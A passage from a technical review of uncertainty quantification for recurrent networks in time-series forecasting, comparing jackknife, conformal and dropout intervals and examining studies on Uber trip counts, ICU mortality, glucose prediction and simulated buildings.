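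Retraining the network for every deleted block would take too long, so the method estimates the new weights from the gradient and curvature of the loss. In the simplest case, a mean of 100 numbers, removing five numbers that each lie 2 above the mean shifts it by $-10/95 = -0.105$, while the estimate is $-10/100 = -0.100$. The interval for a new sequence combines the errors on the deleted blocks with the spread of the forecasts from the altered networks. The errors include noise in the data, which a weight posterior alone leaves out.

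The method works on any trained recurrent network and does not change its forecasts, but the curvature is difficult to compute. With $P$ weights, exact calculation takes time proportional to $P^3$, or about $10^{14}$ operations for an LSTM layer with 52,000 weights. Alaa and van der Schaar use a faster stochastic estimate, but *Conformal Time-Series Forecasting* (Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2021) reports that such shortcuts reduce accuracy and that the method still doesn't scale beyond small datasets.

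### Conformal intervals

Stankevičiūtė and colleagues propose a simpler method, which sets aside part of the data to measure how wrong the network usually is.

1. Train any recurrent network on half of the sequences, for instance 1,000 of 2,000, to forecast the next $H$ values at once.
2. Run it on the $m$ sequences in the other half and record the absolute error at each of the $H$ steps.
3. For each step, sort the errors and take the one with rank $\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha/H)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate.
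4. Add and subtract that error from every new forecast.

With $m = 1000$, $H = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the rank is 981. Dividing $\alpha$ by $H$ is needed because the guarantee covers all five steps together, so that all five true values lie inside their intervals with probability at least 90%. If each step had 90% coverage and the errors were independent, all five would be inside only 59% of the time. The guarantee holds however poor the network is, but a worse network gets wider intervals.

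The blockwise jackknife guarantees coverage of at least $1-2\alpha$, or 80% when $\alpha = 0.1$. Dropout networks and other Bayesian recurrent networks have no such guarantee, because their coverage depends on the model and the approximation being right.

Stankevičiūtė and colleagues compared four LSTM-based methods on artificial series. The noise was either constant or grew over the series, with five levels of each type. The table shows the range of results across those levels. The quantile network learns the ends of the interval directly.

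| Method | Coverage, constant noise | Width | Coverage, growing noise | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 93–95% | 16–17 | 91–93% | 20–49 |
| Jackknife | 100% | 33–98 | 97–100% | 27–105 |
| Quantile network | 65–67% | 9–10 | 57–63% | 12–31 |
| Dropout | 4–6% | 3 | 0–3% | 3–4 |

Dropout missed the 90% target completely. From the lowest to the highest noise level, the conformal intervals widened by a factor of 2.5, while the dropout intervals widened by only 38%. Disagreement between dropout masks reflects only uncertainty about the weights, but most of the error in these series comes from future randomness that no choice of weights could predict. The result is therefore a reason not to treat epistemic spread as a complete interval. It does not apply directly to two methods that the comparison left out: TRUST, whose loss fits the variance to the whole error, and a Bayesian network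 that also learns the noise in the targets.

The jackknife intervals are safe but erratic. As the noise increased, their width rose from 27 at the lowest level to 105 at the second, then fell to 36 at the third. Each figure comes from a single run because the method required too much computation to repeat.

### When the calibration data no longer match

The conformal guarantee assumes that the calibration sequences and the new one are exchangeable, meaning equally likely in any order. Records from different patients at one hospital may satisfy this if nothing changes over time. Windows cut from one long record, such as the load on a power grid, generally do not, because neighbouring windows depend on each other.

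An attack breaks the assumption, as does noise that appears only after calibration. The interval does not widen to signal the problem, because its width is fixed at calibration and is the same for every input. The errors that Dera and colleagues measured on the power data can be used to roughly estimate the damage. Suppose one calibrates 90% intervals for a single forecast on clean data, and the errors are Gaussian with the measured root mean square.

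| Test inputs | Coverage, standard LSTM | Coverage, TRUST LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 90% |
| High Gaussian noise | 50% | 70% |
| FGSM, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 32% | 46% |

The network that stays more accurate keeps more of its coverage, but neither network comes close to the guaranteed 90%. Calibrating on inputs with the expected noise would restore the guarantee for that noise, but would widen the intervals on clean inputs. It would not help against an attacker who chooses the disturbance after calibration.

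One can also combine the two approaches. The guarantee allows any measure of error, so one can divide each calibration error by the network's predictive standard deviation $s(x)$ and call the selected value $\hat q$. The interval for a new input is then

$$\hat y \pm \hat q\, s(x).$$

The variance doesn't need to have the right overall size, because calibration corrects it, and the interval can still widen for an unusual input. If noise doubles both the typical error and $s(x)$, coverage stays at about 90%, but if the error doubles and $s(x)$ rises by only 10%, coverage for Gaussian errors drops to 63%.

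## Studies on field data

Field data are noisy because glucose sensors drift, patients forget to log meals, and demand for rides jumps on New Year's Eve. Studies on such data can show whether an uncertainty estimate is calibrated on ordinary records and useful in practice. They can't show how uncertainty grows with noise, because nobody knows how much noise each record contains. They also provide little evidence about attacks, because accidents seldom produce the worst possible input. Average coverage can be good even when the intervals fail completely on rare inputs. If 1% of records come from a broken sensor and the intervals miss every one of them, coverage falls only from 95% to about 94%.

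### Trip forecasts at Uber

*Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber* (Zhu and Laptev, 2017) describes a forecasting system that the ride-hailing company was running at the time. An encoder with two LSTM layers compresses the last 28 days of trip counts into a short vector. A feedforward network uses this vector and information about holidays to forecast the next day's count. The system approximates the weight posterior with dropout at a rate of 5%, using variational dropout in the LSTM layers and ordinary dropout in the feedforward network.

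The variance of a forecast has two parts:

$$\eta^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\hat y_b - \bar y\big)^2}_{\text{dropout}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\big(y'_v - \hat y'_v\big)^2}_{\text{held-out error}}.$$

The dropout part is the variance of $B$ forecasts of the same day made with different dropout masks, and a few hundred masks were usually enough. The held-out part is the mean squared error on $V$ examples not used in training, and it is the same for every forecast. If the dropout standard deviation is 0.04 on the network's logarithmic scale and the root-mean-square held-out error is 0.03, the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.04^2 + 0.03^2} = 0.05$, and the 95% interval extends about 10% in each direction. If the dropout standard deviation doubles on a holiday, the total rises to 0.085 and the interval becomes 1.7 times as wide.

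The held-out error includes mistakes due to wrong weights, which the dropout part is also supposed to cover, so the sum counts some of the uncertainty twice. Zhu and Laptev acknowledge that their noise estimate is too high when data are limited and accept this as the cautious choice.

They tested the system on eight months of daily trip counts in eight large cities in the United States and Canada. The table shows the percentage of true counts that fell inside the 95% interval.

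| Variance included | Average of eight cities | Chicago | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout in the feedforward network | 78.2 | 71.9 | 85.9 |
| Dropout in the encoder as well | 90.6 | 80.2 | 95.8 |
| Dropout and held-out error | 95.2 | 90.5 | 99.2 |

The interval's coverage is almost exactly right on average, but not for individual cities. The percentages are consistent with a test period of 263 days, which would mean that 25 days fell outside the interval in Chicago and 2 in Boston, when 13 would be correct.

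Zhu and Laptev say that dropout in the encoder captures misspecification, by which they mean inputs unlike the training data. The rise in coverage from 78.2% to 90.6% is weak evidence for this, because random masks in more layers also add variance on days that resemble the training data, and any added variance raises coverage.

An interval based on the held-out error alone would have been a useful comparison. It would have covered about 95% of days if the test months had resembled the held-out months, but the published figures suggest that they did not. If the errors were Gaussian, 90.6% coverage from dropout alone means that the dropout standard deviation was about 85% of the typical test error. Adding the held-out error raised coverage to only 95.2%, so the held-out error must have been about half the test error, and an interval based on it alone would have covered roughly 70% of days.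 By this rough calculation, dropout helped, although the method does not ensure that it adds the right amount of uncertainty.

The dropout part of the uncertainty also varied sensibly between days. New Year's Eve had by far the highest uncertainty of six holidays in the test period, and Zhu and Laptev say it is usually the hardest day to predict.

Uber used the intervals to monitor millions of internal measurements, raising an alert whenever a value fell outside its 95% interval. An earlier forecasting network gave no uncertainty estimates, which led to many false alerts on holidays. In a test on 100 labelled series, the new system caught all 17 true anomalies, and 80.95% of its alerts were correct, which means it raised four false alerts among the 83 normal series. Across all the measurements, precision was 4% better than with the previous ad hoc method. If this means percentage points,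 and overall precision was also near 81%, false alerts fell by about a fifth. The uncertainty calculation took less than ten milliseconds per series.

Zhu and Laptev (2017) presented the same system on Uber's website in September 2017, in *Engineering Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks for Time Series Prediction at Uber*. Both accounts describe Uber's practice in 2017 and are not evidence of its current practice.

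### Risk of death in intensive care

A patient's estimated risk of death can't be checked the way an interval for trip counts can be checked the next day, because the patient either dies or survives. In *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) therefore examined how much the estimated risk depends on which of many equally good networks is used.

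Researchers trained 200 LSTMs, identical except for the random seed, on MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from 46,520 intensive-care patients at one hospital. The networks performed almost identically overall. The area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a patient who died received a higher predicted risk than one who survived, averaged 0.862 with a standard deviation of 0.003. Calibration was also good, with an average gap of 1.6 percentage points between predicted and observed risk.

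For some patients, however, the highest and lowest of the 200 estimates differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points. This range grows with the number of networks, so the standard deviation is a fairer measure of spread. If the estimates were roughly normally distributed, the standard deviation for such a patient would be about 10 points, which is still a lot for a doctor who sees only one estimate.

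Well-calibrated networks can still predict different risks for the same patient. One network might rely mainly on blood pressure and another on kidney function. Each can be right on average about the patients to whom it gives the same risk, while their predictions differ for a patient with normal blood pressure and failing kidneys. Such differences also affected decisions. When Dusenberry and colleagues set each network's alarm threshold to catch 70% of deaths, the networks all gave the same decision for some patients but gave conflicting decisions for others.

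They then built five Bayesian versions with random weights in different layers and an independent Gaussian posterior for each random weight. The embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent each drug, test result or word in the record. The table compares predictions on test patients from MIMIC-III and from eICU, a collection from hospitals across the United States. Predictions are averaged over 200 weight draws, or over the 200 networks of the ensemble. AUC-PR (the area under the precision-recall curve) measures how well the network picks out the patients who died, and higher is better. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the true outcome, and lower is better.

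| Random weights | MIMIC-III AUC-PR | MIMIC-III loss | eICU AUC-PR | eICU loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ensemble) | 0.392 | 0.205 | 0.220 | 0.244 |
| Embeddings | 0.398 | 0.206 | 0.224 | 0.162 |
| Output layer | 0.370 | 0.225 | 0.194 | 0.181 |
| Hidden and output layers | 0.389 | 0.210 | 0.214 | 0.171 |
| LSTM, hidden and output layers | 0.386 | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.158 |
| All layers | 0.383 | 0.210 | 0.228 | 0.154 |

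The ensemble's eICU loss of 0.244 looks like a misprint. Its loss on validation patients was 0.144, and no Bayesian network's loss rose by more than 0.02 between validation and test. On the validation patients, only the network with all layers random had a lower loss than the ensemble.

Dusenberry and colleagues conclude that random embeddings are enough for competitive performance. A single network with random embeddings has 7.2 million parameters, while the ensemble has 1.2 billion, and the two gave similar risk distributions for four example patients. The comparison between layers is less clear than it looks in the table, because tuning selected only 16 LSTM units for the two versions with random LSTM weights, compared with 1,024 for the others. The results for those two versions therefore reflect a much smaller network as well as a different posterior. The version that did best on MIMIC-III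 has fixed recurrent weights, and its uncertainty is about what each item in the record means, not how the network carries information through time.

The posterior widths of the learned embeddings varied with the amount of data. Common words in the clinical notes, such as "the" and "and", had narrow distributions, while "anesthesiologist", with 220 occurrences, had one of the widest. A dropout posterior with a fixed rate could not reflect this difference.

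The networks disagreed more about patients who died, and their disagreement rose with age, as mortality did. This is partly a mathematical effect, because the same disagreement in the class scores changes a risk near 50% much more than one near 5%. However, Dusenberry and colleagues found that the average risk does not determine the spread of the predicted risks, so the spread contains some further information about the patient. They did not test whether more uncertain predictions were more often wrong.

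Choosing a single network also affects patient groups differently. Among the 200 LSTMs, those that did better for men tended to do worse for women (correlation −0.44), so a hospital that picks one by its overall score makes this trade-off without knowing it.

### Glucose forecasts and their errors

Tan and McBeth (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes*, tested whether uncertainty is higher where errors are larger. Their data come from 25 people with type 1 diabetes, who wore glucose sensors for at least two weeks in everyday life. Tan and McBeth trained the networks on the first 60% of each person's record and tested them on the last 20%.

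They compared dropout with evidential regression, in which the network's output layer returns the four parameters of a predictive distribution. One forward pass gives both a forecast and its uncertainty, without a posterior over the weights. The dropout networks also had fixed recurrent weights, because dropout acted only on a layer after the LSTM or GRU. The linear model in the last row has an exact Gaussian posterior.

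The table is for forecasts 30 minutes ahead, with heart rate among the inputs. Calibration error is the average gap between the nominal and actual coverage of the intervals. The last column is the rank correlation between the forecasts' uncertainty and their error, which is 1 if more uncertain forecasts are always less accurate and 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Model | Mean relative error | Calibration error | Correlation of uncertainty with error |
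|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, dropout | 4.66% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| GRU, dropout | 4.80% | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| LSTM, evidential | 4.24% | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| GRU, evidential | 4.33% | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Bayesian linear regression | 5.69% | 0.12 | 0.48 |

The calibration figures slightly understate dropout's performance, because its intervals leave out the noise in future readings, which Uber's system adds separately. This omission does not affect the correlation, because adding the same noise variance to every forecast would leave the ranking unchanged. With a correlation of 0.15, the dropout uncertainty is of very little use for identifying which forecasts to distrust.

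The linear model has a much higher correlation, although its forecasts are the worst. Its variance depends only on the inputs and tends to be largest when they are far from their average. Extreme glucose readings are probably harder to forecast, so even this crude measure would be high for many of the large errors. This may also partly explain the success of the evidential networks and of Toure and Stephens's air-pollution LSTM.

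Like TRUST and DeepAR, the evidential networks are trained with a loss that fits the predicted variance to the errors. They again do better than networks that rely on the spread between predictions from different weight draws.

Tan and McBeth also compared the uncertainty with five zones of clinical risk, from none to extreme, that diabetes experts had defined. The correlation was 0.07 for the dropout LSTM and 0.20 for the evidential one. About 97% of all forecasts fall in the zone with no risk, and with so many ties the correlation can't be much above 0.3. The evidential LSTM therefore reaches about two-thirds of that maximum and the dropout LSTM less than a quarter.

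Low glucose can cause convulsions and coma. With dropout, the LSTM detected 88% of low-glucose episodes, up from 80% without it. The area under the precision-recall curve fell slightly, from 0.91 to 0.89, so the network probably raised more alarms without making them more accurate.

Islam, Deighan and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Neural Architecture Selection under Uncertainty for Subject-Specific Blood Glucose Forecasting*, use Gaussian weight posteriors and add a variance for sensor noise to the variance between predictions from different weight draws. Their glucose forecaster is a convolutional network, and they tried the Bayesian LSTM only on artificial electrocardiograms, but their acceptance rule would suit recurrent networks equally well. They score each forecast window by its squared error relative to the predicted variance, plus a penalty for large variances, and accept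 a network only if every window for every person scores within a set limit. A network that combines large errors with small predicted variances for one patient therefore fails, even if its average score is good. Some networks failed despite strong support from the training data, as measured by an estimate of $p(D)$.

Conformal calibration can also widen dropout intervals that are too narrow. In *Uncertainty-aware fourier-encoded attentive Bi-GRU for non-invasive blood glucose estimation*, a bidirectional GRU estimates glucose from pulse and skin signals. Its 200 dropout passes give the centre and relative scale of each interval, and the errors on a held-out tenth of the training data determine the final width.

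### Simulated buildings and benchmark series

Sapkota and colleagues separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty more cleanly than the other applied studies because their data are simulated. The aleatoric part covers the random course of an earthquake or storm and the unknown properties of the building, such as its damping. Both are inputs to the LSTM, so they obtain this part by running the network on many sampled events and buildings. They obtain the epistemic part by keeping the inputs fixed and varying the dropout mask. With real sensors, the inputs would be uncertain, and this separation would be harder.

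The largest example from Sapkota and colleagues is a 37-storey steel frame in strong wind. The predicted floor movements match the simulation closely. Uncertainty is much higher for the strain in a ground-floor column, which they calculate from the predicted movements. Strain, which is known to be harder to reproduce, depends on small differences between movements, so small errors in the movements can be large relative to the strain. If two points move 100 and 98 millimetres, each with an independent standard deviation of 1 millimetre, the difference of 2 millimetres has a standard deviation of 1.4 millimetres.

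Higher uncertainty for a quantity that is harder to predict is a good sign, but it does not show that uncertainty is also higher for the storms the network predicts badly. Sapkota and colleagues draw 95% bands around example responses but do not report how many true values fall inside them. Their 200 test simulations of the frame would have been enough to measure this.

Sardar, Noor and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty quantification for variational Bayesian dropout based deep bidirectional LSTM networks*, classified time series from two datasets in the UCR archive, a standard benchmark collection. They compared a bidirectional LSTM with variational dropout and a Gaussian prior against a version with a variational autoencoder, which compresses its input into a few random variables. The dropout version had lower total uncertainty on both datasets. They take this as a sign of more stable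 and reliable predictions, though low uncertainty is desirable only if the errors are equally small.

Sardar and colleagues also found that SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of a rare class by interpolating between real ones, improved accuracy. However, SMOTE can distort the predicted probabilities. If 10% of real heartbeats are abnormal but half of the training examples are, a network with no useful information about a trace will predict a 50% risk instead of 10%. Any calibration test should therefore use the original class proportions.
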